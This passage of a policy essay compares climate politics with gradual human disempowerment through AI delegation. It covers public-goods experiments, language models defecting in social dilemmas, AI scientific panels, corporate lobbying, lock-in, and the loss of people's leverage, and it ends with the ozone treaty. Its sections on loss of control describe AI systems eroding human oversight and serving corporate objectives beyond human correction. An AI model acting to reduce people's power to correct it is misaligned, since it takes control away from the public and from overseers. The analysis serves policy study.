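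Believing in a high risk made a large difference, which supports the case for advisers. Someone who gives gradual disempowerment a small chance is like the students facing a 10 per cent risk. The experiment suggests that many more groups would succeed if an adviser could show such people that the risk was 90 per cent. But five successes in ten groups are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 20 to 80 per cent. The students also couldn't talk to each other and didn't answer to voters or shareholders.

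Later researchers let players communicate. In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change in a public goods game*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) used a 50 per cent risk and let some groups announce non-binding pledges. The pledges raised the number of successes from five in ten to seven among groups whose members began with equal money, and from two to six among unequal groups. Talking seems to help most when people have to work out who should pay more, which is also a large part of climate negotiations.

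### A threshold that nobody can locate

The players in these games knew exactly how much they had to contribute to prevent a catastrophe. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when players don't know the amount. Groups of ten could contribute chips to prevent a catastrophe that would cost each player €15. Each player had ten chips worth 10 cents each and ten worth €1 each. Every chip contributed also paid 5 cents to each player.

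When the players knew that 150 chips would prevent the catastrophe, most groups contributed that many. If each member had promised 15 chips and the others kept their word, a player who held back one expensive chip would save €1 but lose €15.05, so nobody had a reason to cheat.

In another version, the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Within that range, each additional chip contributed lowered the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to each player. With the 5-cent payment, contributing an expensive chip earned a player 20 cents but cost €1. The same chip was worth €2 to the whole group, so the group would have earned the most if everyone had contributed everything. Cooperation collapsed, and the catastrophe became almost certain. Uncertainty about how much the players would lose had no such effect.

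The players could propose a group target and make pledges before they contributed. In the uncertain version, they tended to propose more than they pledged and pledge more than they gave. Governments' national climate plans fell short of their joint goals in much the same way.

How precise would an adviser have to be? With a range of *w* chips, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1/*w*. Contributing an expensive chip therefore pays for itself if

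15/*w* + 0.05 > 1,

which requires *w* to be below about 16. The adviser would have to locate the threshold to within about 5 per cent on either side of 150. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested narrower ranges in *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points*, and found a sharp dividing line between ranges where groups often succeeded and ranges where free riding won. An adviser that narrowed the range from 100 chips to 50 would have improved everyone's knowledge and probably changed nothing.

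Climate scientists have made no predictions nearly this precise about tipping points, and much climate damage has no threshold at all. Nobody can yet say whether institutions stop serving people when AI does half the work, nearly all of it, or never. An AI adviser might one day find out, but greater intelligence would not reveal a sharp boundary if the loss of influence has none.

### People who delegate the game

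In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) had people play a game close to Milinski's, with a 90 per cent risk. Some participants played for themselves, while others had to choose an artificial agent from a menu or set one up, and could not interfere once play began. Groups that delegated contributed more and succeeded more often. The benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people with agents, and participants wrongly expected the agents to be less generous than people.

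The researchers think the agents worked as commitment devices. People who see someone else hold back may retaliate or give up, but they can't once they have instructed an agent. Here delegation helped a group reach its goal, the opposite of what Kulveit and colleagues fear. It is a limited case, though, because the agents followed simple rules, everyone in the fully delegated groups had to use one, and no agent could make its owner richer than the other owners going into the next game.

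In the follow-up study *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (2025), Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues had the same groups play a second game after giving participants a chance to reprogram their agents. Those who delegated again contributed more than those who played for themselves, but did not succeed more often. Some groups narrowly missed the target because of small errors in their instructions. Participants could not intervene during the game, which made the agents useful as commitments but also meant that nobody could correct these errors.

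### Language models in social dilemmas

Unlike the agents in those experiments, language models can think for themselves, but the evidence so far suggests that better reasoning does not automatically make them cooperative. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) gave each model 100 points to keep or put into a pool that doubled in value and was then split equally among all players. OpenAI's GPT-4o shared its points 96 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, shared only 20 per cent of the time. In repeated games, groups with more reasoning models earned less.

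*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a repeated game in which models could join an institution that could reward and punish. Some ordinary models built up and maintained high levels of cooperation, while the o1 reasoning models struggled to. This is a reason to doubt that smarter advisers will solve collective problems simply by being smarter, although all these models are now old.

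*CoopEval* (2026), a comparison of ways to get AI models to cooperate, found that newer models usually defected in one-off dilemmas, whether or not they reasoned first. They cooperated much more when they could sign contracts that tied payments to the outcome, or hand the decision to a mediator. Repeating the game helped less when the partners kept changing. Capable models can therefore recognise a good agreement and keep it when breaking it would lower their payoff. But the contracts worked because the software running the game enforced them, and states have no equivalent enforcer above them.

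None of these studies measured what happens when a model advises a person with something at stake. A model that gives its points away to strangers is also not clearly a good adviser. For a user who wanted as many points as possible, o1 was a faithful delegate and GPT-4o was not. The games show that a model can be better at serving its own user and worse for the group, which is a small-scale example of the gap between individual and collective control.

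### Information, bargaining and verification

An adviser could help in three ways, which people in the debate often confuse. It could provide information about what is happening and what will follow. It could help with bargaining by finding deals and explaining them to the people who have to accept them. And it could help with verification by checking whether others are keeping their promises.

The climate case is best as a test of whether knowing about a danger is enough to prevent it. Governments had increasingly certain reports from the IPCC from 1990 onwards, and these were not enough. The test is less complete for the public, because many people heard about the science through campaigns designed to discredit it. The case also provides little evidence about the effect of advice on an actor's own interests, although governments could easily see without the IPCC that they would save money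 by leaving emissions cuts to others.

Bargaining is a weaker test because all the help came from humans. Thousands of diplomats have spent more than three decades negotiating over the climate, and have produced agreements with broad membership and modest obligations. Better negotiators might have done more. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues had a language model draft statements for small groups of British people who disagreed about political questions. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups became less divided. But nobody in those groups had to give up money or power by agreeing, and in Barrett's model the difficulty begins after everyone has found the ideal treaty.

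Verification worked fairly well for fossil carbon dioxide. Fuel is bought, sold and taxed, so analysts can estimate the world's fossil emissions to within about 5 per cent, and outside reviewers checked the accounts of countries with Kyoto targets. But Canada left the Kyoto Protocol when it was already clear that it would miss its target, and more checking could not have made leaving less attractive than staying.

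AI delegation would be harder to verify than emissions were, because a company's account of who made its decisions is much weaker evidence than a factory's fuel bill. AI auditors could help by reading far more records than human auditors can. AI might also make a stronger kind of promise possible. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers players who each submit a program that can read the other's before it acts. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates only if the other program is identical to it, and otherwise defects. The two programs then cooperate, even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, and neither player can gain by switching, because a player who submitted a different program would be met with defection.

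No climate negotiator had anything like this, so the climate record can't rule it out. States could perhaps come close to it by letting each other inspect the AI systems that carry out an agreement. But the promise is only reliable if neither government can override its system later. Each would have to give up some control over its own AI to gain collective control over an arms race or the pace of automation. If the agreement turned out badly, they would have made the kind of irreversible delegation it was meant to prevent.

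### Scientific panels for AI

These advisers remain hypothetical, but governments have started to copy the IPCC. The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, grew out of the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. The UN General Assembly created a separate body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025.

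| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Assess research on climate change, its effects and possible responses | Assess research on the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and on ways to manage them | Assess research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI outside military use |
| Policy recommendations | None | None | None |
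| Who settles the text | Scientists write it; governments approve the summary line by line | Independent experts, after comments from a panel that governments and international bodies nominate | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity |
| Pace | A full assessment every five to seven years | Yearly, with shorter updates | Yearly |
| Effect so far | Scientific basis for the climate treaties and many national targets | A shared reference for officials; no treaty has followed | Too recent to judge |

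The new bodies are faster, and they need to be, because an assessment that took six years would describe AI systems that nobody still used. But they don't ask governments to agree to each line. Line-by-line approval is slow and lets governments weaken the wording, though it also makes it harder for them to claim later that they never accepted the findings. The AI Safety Report doesn't require this approval, so a minister can praise it without having agreed to any of it.

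Experts also agree less about loss of control to AI than they did about climate change. The IPCC's scientists were already certain of the basic mechanism in their first report. The first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025) records wide disagreement about loss of control in general, with some experts finding it implausible and others likely. It discusses a "passive" form, close to gradual disempowerment, in which people come to rely on AI for important decisions and stop exercising meaningful oversight. It also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which officials who act early may impose rules that prove unnecessary, and those who wait for proof may leave people unprotected.

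Political support is uneven too. The General Assembly created the UN panel by consensus, but when it appointed the members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour and the United States and Paraguay voted against. The United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, opposed the panel's membership before the panel had produced anything. By contrast, it took part in the IPCC for more than three decades before deciding to leave.

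It is hard to tell whether either AI body has changed what governments do. The European Union finished its AI Act before the first full Safety Report appeared, so the Act's limits on delegation can't be a response to that report. The IPCC's influence also took time to show. In 2015 governments asked it to study 1.5 °C of warming, and its 2018 report found that limiting warming to that level would require net carbon dioxide emissions to reach zero around 2050. Many governments then adopted net-zero targets, which are still promises about future emissions.

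The AI panels currently cannot tell governments how likely a loss of control is or how much delegation would cause it, the two numbers that mattered most in the experiments. The UN panel also has no mandate to examine armed forces, where rivalry gives states some of their strongest reasons to let AI make decisions.

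## Entrenched interests and the power to correct course

A scientific panel helps a government that lacks information, but it helps much less when the government already understands the danger and a powerful domestic group opposes action. Some political scientists think this kind of opposition explains climate policy better than free riding does. If they are right, climate change is a weaker precedent for losing collective control, because some people did steer the outcome and got much of what they wanted.

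### Conflict inside countries

Many economists see free riding as the main obstacle to climate action. Martin Weitzman called overcoming it "the core problem" of global climate politics, according to BloombergQuint's *All Politics Is Local, Including Climate Politics*. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger found little evidence of free riding. They reasoned that governments worried about free riders would match each other's cuts and do little until a treaty restrained them. But governments have adopted climate policies whether or not others did the same, and with or without a treaty.

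Aklin and Mildenberger attribute climate policy to conflict within countries. A carbon tax hurts coal miners, steelworks and the towns that depend on them, and helps people who build wind farms or care strongly about the climate. A government's policy depends on which side is stronger.

Sweden fits this account well. It has taxed carbon since 1991 and now charges more than $100 a tonne for many uses of fuel. It produces about 0.5 per cent of the world's output, so in Nordhaus's model a selfish Swedish government would charge about 20 cents a tonne.

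Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, reply that standard models of free riding predict neither of the patterns that Aklin and Mildenberger looked for. In the ten-country model, each country cuts 1 unit without any treaty, and still cuts 1 unit if the others cut 10, so a government that acts alone and ignores its neighbours is behaving as the model predicts. If damage grows faster than temperature, a country would even cut slightly less when others cut more. Kennard and Schnakenberg seem right that the missing patterns are not evidence against free riding.

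Aklin and Mildenberger (2023), in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, maintain that free-riding theorists have still not produced evidence for their view. *Collective Action in an Asymmetric World* offers some evidence. Small countries benefit little from their own emissions cuts, so they have the strongest reason to leave cuts to others. Governments' pledges before the Paris conference fit this pattern, with larger countries promising more in proportion to their past emissions. But pledges may not be kept, and a small country can do far more than its own interest requires, as Sweden has.

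*Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, by Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, reports three experiments in ten major emitting countries that tested whether a foreign government's pledge makes people more willing to support ambitious climate policy at home. Only unconditional pledges did. Promises to cut emissions if others do the same had no such effect, even though they are a natural answer to free riding. The result also fits poorly with a purely domestic explanation, because it suggests that voters care what other countries do.

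Both explanations can apply to the same country. On the 2018 estimates, each tonne emitted does $417 of damage worldwide, including $48 in the United States. Free riding can explain why the United States did not charge its emitters the full $417, but not why it charged them almost nothing instead of $48. In dollar terms, free riding accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the gap between the worldwide damage and what emitters were charged. That share understates the influence of domestic opponents, because a treaty that solved free riding would still have needed Senate approval.

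### Owners who would lose everything

*Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2021) describes climate politics as a contest between two groups of owners. One group owns things that cause warming, such as oil fields, coal plants and cattle farms, and the other owns things that warming threatens, such as coastal houses and fisheries. Climate policy lowers the value of the first group's property, while a lack of policy lowers the value of the second's. In the extreme case, an owner stands to lose everything, and the paper calls the resulting conflict "existential politics".

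Their theory separates free riders, who want other countries to cut emissions, from obstructors, who want nobody to. Saudi Arabia worked hard to undermine the IPCC's report on 1.5 °C of warming. A free rider would have had no reason to do that, since other countries' cuts would have cost it nothing. But Saudi Arabia sells oil, which is worth less if anyone burns less of it.

According to Colgan and colleagues, owners of fossil fuel assets hardly needed to fight climate policy until the mid-1990s. Governments already protected these owners because the economy depended on their assets, and most owners of property threatened by climate change did not yet know they were at risk. As demands for climate policy grew, the fossil fuel owners organised. By 2019 the five largest private oil companies were spending more than $200 million a year on climate-related lobbying.

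Colgan and colleagues expected those who stand to lose from climate change to organise too once the damage became visible, and in 2017 investors who held $22 trillion asked governments to keep supporting the Paris Agreement. Little of this mobilisation has lasted. Van 't Klooster and Hochstenbach (2026) note that banks and insurers have abandoned important climate initiatives and still help to finance fossil fuels. Ski resorts have rarely become centres of climate activism, and highly exposed coastal states in America keep voting for parties that deny climate change.

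Van 't Klooster and Hochstenbach say the reasons are unclear. Free riding may be one of them. A national climate law can wipe out the value of a coal mine in that country, but it barely reduces the sea level rise that threatens a beachfront property. The mine's owner therefore has much more to gain from lobbying than the beachfront owner. If free riding is one of the reasons, neither theory is enough on its own, because the owners who want climate policy face the free-rider problem that Aklin and Mildenberger play down.

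Green argues in *Existential Politics* that governments misdiagnosed climate change by concentrating on measuring and trading tonnes of emissions and ignoring who would win and lose. Governments could make a similar mistake with AI. A treaty that counted automated tasks would not address which companies and officials would lose money or power if people took those tasks back.

### What Exxon knew

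The fossil fuel industry could have steered the outcome deliberately only if it understood what it was doing. Exxon is the best-documented case. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) collects all 16 known projections of global warming that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003. The scientists modelled 12 of these themselves, mostly with academic partners, and took the other four from other researchers.

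Supran and colleagues then compared each projection with the warming that followed. Ten of the 16, or 63 per cent, agreed with the measurements within the margin of error. Counting each graph or table once, rather than every scenario in it, gives 10 out of 12, or 83 per cent. On average the projections showed 0.20 °C of warming per decade, about the same as those of academic and government scientists. Exxon's scientists also correctly predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years.

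In public the company's leaders expressed much more doubt. Lee Raymond, then chief executive, wrote in 2000 that scientists did not understand climate change well enough to make reasonable predictions. In 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, was still stressing uncertainty about the main causes of climate change. ExxonMobil denies that it misled people. Two of the three researchers have given expert advice in lawsuits against oil companies, but anyone can check the old projections against the temperature record.

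The company's scientists published some of these projections in academic journals, and Charney's group had reported similar conclusions to the US government in 1979, so the company was not keeping the science secret from governments. But the campaigns could make action politically harder by giving voters and legislators a reason to doubt what the government's own scientists were telling them.

It is hard to measure how much difference this made, but *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (Meng and Rode, 2019) estimates the effect of lobbying on one bill. The Waxman–Markey bill, which would have capped American emissions, passed the House of Representatives in 2009 but died in the Senate. Meng and Rode combined lobbying records with estimates of what each listed company stood to gain or lose, and concluded that lobbying lowered the bill's chance of becoming law from 55 per cent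 without lobbying to 42 per cent. That is the combined effect of lobbying for and against the bill by companies in many industries, so it does not show what fossil fuel companies achieved on their own.

American oil companies also had little to do with the largest part of the growth in emissions. China accounts for about three-fifths of the rise in the world's fossil emissions since 1990, and it built its coal plants because it wanted electricity and steel. China has its own powerful coal interests, but they did not need to deceive anyone about the climate to get those plants built. So a few interests can help explain some important defeats, especially in the United States, but not the whole outcome.

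### Russell's machine

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the production web story, suggests thinking of the fossil fuel industry as an AI system with a fixed objective, profit. In a Financial Times interview that the NZ Herald republished, he calls it "a machine that has human components but functions as a machine" and says it has "outwitted the rest of the human race".

Russell's reading differs from the view that no one was in control. In the ten-country model, nobody tries to warm the planet or to stop others from preventing the warming, which is a side effect of ten separate decisions. On Russell's reading, something did pursue a goal, met resistance and won, and that goal belonged to the organisation rather than to greedy owners. An oil executive may privately worry about the climate, but one who stopped defending the oil business would probably be replaced by someone who would defend it.

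The two readings lead to different remedies. If the problem is free riding, governments need an agreement that makes cutting emissions in each country's interest. If Russell is right, governments need to change what companies pursue or reduce companies' power over policy. A treaty that did neither would face the same corporate opposition in every country.

Russell's reading also makes intent alignment less reassuring. An AI system that does what an oil company wants would pursue the company's objective more efficiently. Exxon's human employees published some of their findings and left memos that journalists found decades later. A company run by software that follows instructions might have fewer people who could object or leak information.

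However, comparing the industry to a superintelligent machine overstates its cunning. The industry doesn't need to be very clever to survive, because it sells something billions of people want. Private profit also can't be its whole objective, because many of the largest producers belong to states, which want oil money to pay for public services or to stay in power.

Fortune (2026) reports that at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Russell called it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private AI companies gamble with everyone's lives. This criticism makes sense only if governments still have the power to stop the companies.

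### How wealth protects the activity that made it

Colgan and colleagues describe a loop in which policy changes what an asset is worth, the asset's value determines how much power its owner has, and that power shapes the next policy. Owners can spend their money on lobbying, but they often don't need to, because politicians avoid harming a large employer. In the Polish town of Bełchatów, one company runs a coal mine and power plants that supply a fifth of the country's electricity. It employs 8,000 of the town's 60,000 people, and nearly everyone else depends on it indirectly.

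A small example with invented numbers shows why timing matters. Suppose an industry would grow by 5 per cent a year without restrictions, and public pressure would take 8 percentage points off that growth. The industry's influence cancels *w* points of the pressure, and *w* rises and falls with its wealth. Its yearly growth, in percentage points, is then

5 − (8 − *w*) = *w* − 3.

If *w* is 2 when the pressure begins, the industry at first shrinks by 1 per cent a year, which reduces its influence and makes it shrink faster. If *w* is 4, it grows by 1 per cent a year and gains influence, so the same public demand fails. An industry that would otherwise grow by more than 8 per cent a year keeps growing under this pressure even if it starts with no influence. AI companies' revenues have been growing much faster than that, so shrinking them would take much stronger pressure.

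The companies have also begun to spend heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. It opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored an AI safety law in New York and was running for Congress. Meta has set aside about $65 million for state elections. It spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each.

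So far the spending has had mixed results. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, though several large technology companies wanted the ban. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. New York passed Bores's law, but the governor narrowed it before signing.

AI companies are also less united than the oil companies were in the 1990s. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. This division may make the loop weaker than it was for fossil fuels. But both sides of the contest over these rules get their money from selling AI, so neither has much reason to campaign for less use of it.

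Nearly all of this spending concerns rules for companies that build AI. The clearest sign of resistance to limits on delegation is a July 2025 letter in which more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mercedes-Benz, asked the European Commission to delay the AI Act's main obligations by two years. Those obligations include the rules on human oversight of high-risk systems, which governments later postponed by 12 to 16 months, though the letter may not have caused the delay. Most of the companies buy AI rather than sell it, so a lobby for delegation could become much larger than the AI industry.

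### What remains after people stop

*Lock-in* occurs when past investments, habits and institutions make it hard to change course. Gregory Unruh applied the idea to fossil fuels in *Understanding carbon lock-in* (2000). He argued that technologies and institutions develop together. As more people buy cars, governments build more roads, businesses open filling stations and developers build suburbs that only drivers can reach. Each change makes a car more useful and life without one harder. Engineers train to improve cars, and government departments and trade unions form around them. By then a better alternative may exist, but no buyer can switch to it alone.

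Equipment also lasts a long time. *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target* (Tong et al., 2019) estimates how much the world's power plants, factories, vehicles and buildings would emit from 2018 onwards if used for their normal lifetimes. The total is 658 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, with a range of 226 to 1,479 billion. At 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes, the central figure would add 0.3 °C of warming. Owners lose money if they close plants early, which gives them a reason to oppose policies that would force them to do so.

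Carbon dioxide lasts longer than the equipment that emits it. The IPCC estimated in 2013 that 15 to 40 per cent of the carbon dioxide emitted by 2100 would stay in the air for more than 1,000 years. Yet warming roughly stops when net carbon dioxide emissions reach zero, because two effects nearly cancel each other. The oceans and forests keep absorbing carbon dioxide, which slowly reduces the heat that the air traps, while the oceans are still warming in response to past emissions. *Is there warming in the pipeline?* (MacDougall et al., 2020) compared climate models and found an average temperature change of −0.07 °C in the 50 years after emissions stop, with results from −0.36 to +0.29 °C.

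Humanity can therefore stop most further warming whenever it manages to stop emitting, but it can't easily undo the warming it has caused. Lowering the temperature by 0.1 °C would require removing about 220 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, about five years of current emissions. Sea levels would keep rising for centuries in any case.

AI delegation leaves no lasting physical residue like carbon dioxide. A company can cancel a software contract this month and give the work back to people, if it can still find people able to do it. Kulveit and colleagues expect that to become harder because of what they call "anticipatory disinvestment". When people expect AI to take over a kind of work, fewer of them train for it and fewer firms pay for training. The shortage of skilled people then becomes a reason to use AI, even before it is better at the job. A hospital that stopped training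 radiologists today would need about a decade to train new ones.

Unruh's account of cars applies well to AI delegation. Once suppliers, customers and regulators all expect instant answers from each other's AI systems, a firm that went back to human staff would be like a household without a car in a distant suburb. But AI systems become commercially obsolete in a year or two, whereas a coal plant runs for 40, so buyers get many more chances to change direction, as long as they still have the skills and authority to do so.

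### The leverage that delegation removes

A government that has missed every climate goal can still pass a carbon tax next year, collect it and send inspectors to power plants. Most countries keep these powers to correct course as the climate warms, though governments have not used them enough. But extreme warming could weaken poor states badly, and the Marshall Islands may lose much of their land.

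Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI delegation could damage people's power to correct course. Institutions have listened to people partly because they could not function without them.

| What institutions need from people | How people can use it | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Workers strike, resign or refuse to join a harmful industry | Employers could manage without them |
| Money | Customers boycott; taxpayers demand a say | AI firms could trade with each other and pay most of the taxes |
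| Security | Soldiers and police refuse to act against the public | Automated forces could follow any order |

The power to refuse has mattered in practice. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that institutions have often done terrible things to the people they depended on. But they point out that this dependence still gave people some influence, and that a system that could not meet basic needs would eventually fail. AI could remove that limit by ending institutions' dependence on people.

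The argument about taxes is the easiest to test. In rich countries, about half of all tax revenue comes from personal income taxes and social security contributions, which fall mostly on wages. If wages shrank and governments relied on AI profits instead, they would have less to lose by ignoring their citizens. Some governments already rely on oil in much this way. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) found that oil-rich states tend to be less democratic. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over long periods and found no sign that growing dependence on oil made them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The evidence suggests that strong institutions can survive after citizens lose this leverage, but that building them afterwards may be much harder.

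Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two economic outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people stay comfortable or even get richer, perhaps through a basic income, while AI systems direct a growing share of resources. In "absolute disempowerment", people can no longer afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. People in the first situation might see little reason to act, and might have little power left to do so by the time they reached the second. Climate damage, by contrast, usually becomes easier to notice as it grows, and the people who notice it can still vote, strike and sue.

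### Owners and voters with legal rights

Owners and voters hold legal rights that don't depend on whether anybody needs their labour. Shareholders can dismiss a board that hands too much to AI, and voters can elect a government that forbids doing so. For example, most pensioners in rich democracies neither work nor serve in the army, yet governments protect their pensions carefully because they vote in large numbers.

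Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation becomes permanent disempowerment only if it erodes people's real influence and realistic ways of restoring that influence then disappear. A critic of this objection would need separate evidence for each step. People who delegate may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement, so evidence that AI handles more work every year does not show that people are losing control.

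The example of the pensioners is weaker than it looks, though, because the officials who pay their pensions and the judges who enforce their rights have parents and expect to grow old themselves. No society has yet tested whether a right to vote survives when machines do nearly all the work of counting the votes and enforcing the result, and the whole population is in the pensioners' position.

Legal rights have also failed people who lacked the power to enforce them. Black Americans gained a constitutional right to vote free of racial discrimination in 1870, but southern states kept most of them from using it for much of the next century. The civil rights movement won that right back partly with economic leverage. In 1955 Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, who made up most of the city's bus passengers, began a boycott of its segregated buses that lasted more than a year and cost the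 bus company much of its income. But a court ruling ended segregation on those buses. The episode supports both sides, since the protesters needed the law as well as economic leverage.

The objection is strongest for the near future. As long as owners and voters keep legal control and know what is happening, they could limit delegation before their other leverage weakens. A law requiring human judges or police commanders would help preserve the means of enforcing every other law. Owners are a less dependable safeguard than voters, because relatively few people own much, and those who do often profit from delegation.

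### The two speeds

Global fossil emissions have grown by about 1.5 per cent a year since 1990. At that rate they would double in 47 years. AI has improved much faster. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it reported that this length had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. It later lowered some of the recent values by up to 20 per cent.

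Legislation is slow by comparison. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the first of its duties for high-risk systems will apply in December 2027, 80 months later. In that time, emissions growing at their average rate since 1990 would rise by about 10 per cent, while the length of tasks AI systems can complete would grow more than 5,000-fold if it doubled every 196 days. The second figure is not a forecast, since the trend may not last and tests are tidier than real jobs, but it shows how much less time lawmakers have before the AI systems they are writing about become obsolete.

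But people lose influence only when they hand work over to AI, and that has happened more slowly. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of firms that saw any effect on their profits stayed at 37 per cent. Many firms seem to be trying AI without yet depending on it.

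Sienicki and Sienicki call the difference between what AI can do and what people can control the "capability–control gap". They caution that a widening gap does not by itself prove that control is inadequate, because existing safeguards may have spare capacity. Nobody has measured how much. A fast process can also provoke a faster response, such as the training pauses of 2026, whereas slow warming let governments put off decisions for decades.

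A government that delays a carbon tax by ten years faces a hotter planet and higher costs, but it can still pass the tax. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, limits on delegation may be harder to pass after a delay, because the people who want them would have less power to demand them. At present people still have most of that power. In the United States, workers earn most of the national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy.

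## Where control was recovered

Governments corrected course most successfully on the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would rise into this layer and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. More ultraviolet radiation would then reach the ground and cause more skin cancer. The problem was structured like global warming. People controlled their own spray cans, each can did negligible damage, and the damage fell on people all over the world.

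### The Montreal Protocol

The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC sprays in the late 1970s, but other uses kept growing. In 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that promised research and cooperation but set no limits. British scientists reported a seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica the same year. In September 1987, before anyone had proved that CFCs caused the hole, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. Industrialised countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999.

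The United States pushed hard for the ozone treaty and had a selfish reason to. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) compares what American officials expected from the treaty with what economists expected from the Kyoto Protocol.

| | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, with all members cutting | about $3,600 billion | $21 billion |
| The same cuts by the United States alone | about $1,400 billion | $21 billion |
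| Kyoto Protocol | $12 billion | $325 billion |

The Montreal estimates are in 1985 dollars and the Kyoto ones in 1990 dollars. Most of the Montreal benefit comes from skin cancer deaths avoided over nearly two centuries, so the figure depends heavily on the discount rate, but the margin is very wide. Acting alone, the United States could expect about $65 of benefit for every dollar it spent, while Kyoto would have returned less than 4 cents.

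The ten-country model shows why this ratio matters. Suppose each country emits 10 units, so it can cut at most 10. When *b* and *c* both equal 1, a country acting alone cuts 1 unit. If cutting costs a tenth as much (*c* = 0.1), it cuts *b*/*c* = 10 units, which eliminates its emissions without any treaty. Free riding stops being a problem when each country's own benefit justifies the full cost of eliminating its emissions.

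Some countries were in a different position from the United States. Britain and France had companies that exported CFCs, and China and India expected hundreds of millions of their people to buy refrigerators. The treaty had to be acceptable to countries like these, or CFC production would have moved to them.

CFCs were easier to control because few companies made them. The American company DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply, yet CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue. DuPont had largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when regulation seemed less likely. In 1986 it said that substitutes were possible within about five years if regulation made them worth selling, and it supported international limits. A global rule would also bind its European competitors, and DuPont could expect to sell them the replacements. An oil company that sells almost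 nothing else cannot give up its main product as easily.

The substitutes were therefore "available" in 1987 only in the sense that chemists expected to find them. The threat of regulation did much to bring them to market, so governments that wait for a cheap substitute before regulating may wait too long.

Two other provisions dealt with holdouts. From 1990, members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and the ban later extended to refrigerators and other products that contained CFCs. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett gives these trade measures much of the credit for the treaty's success. Once most large economies had joined, a country that stayed out lost suppliers and customers. The threat was also credible, because blocking the imports protected members' industries from competitors who still used CFCs. The treaty took effect only after countries that used two-thirds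 of the world's CFCs had ratified it, so no small group had to start the boycott alone.

The other provision was a fund that the richer members set up in 1990 to pay the additional costs of poorer countries, which already had ten extra years to comply. It started with $160 million for three years, plus $80 million if China and India joined, which both soon did. These sums were small compared with what the United States alone expected to gain.

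Governments also made the treaty easy to tighten. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can speed up the phase-out of a chemical the treaty already covers, and the decision binds every member without new ratification. In 1990 governments replaced the original 50% cut with a full phase-out, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. At the climate talks in Antalya, by contrast, a minority of states could block a text.

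Every member of the United Nations has now joined the treaty, and countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals it controls. The treaty requires a scientific assessment every four years. According to the 2022 assessment, ozone is expected to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. American government scientists ranked the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole as the fifth smallest since 1992, although the hole's size also depends on the weather each year.

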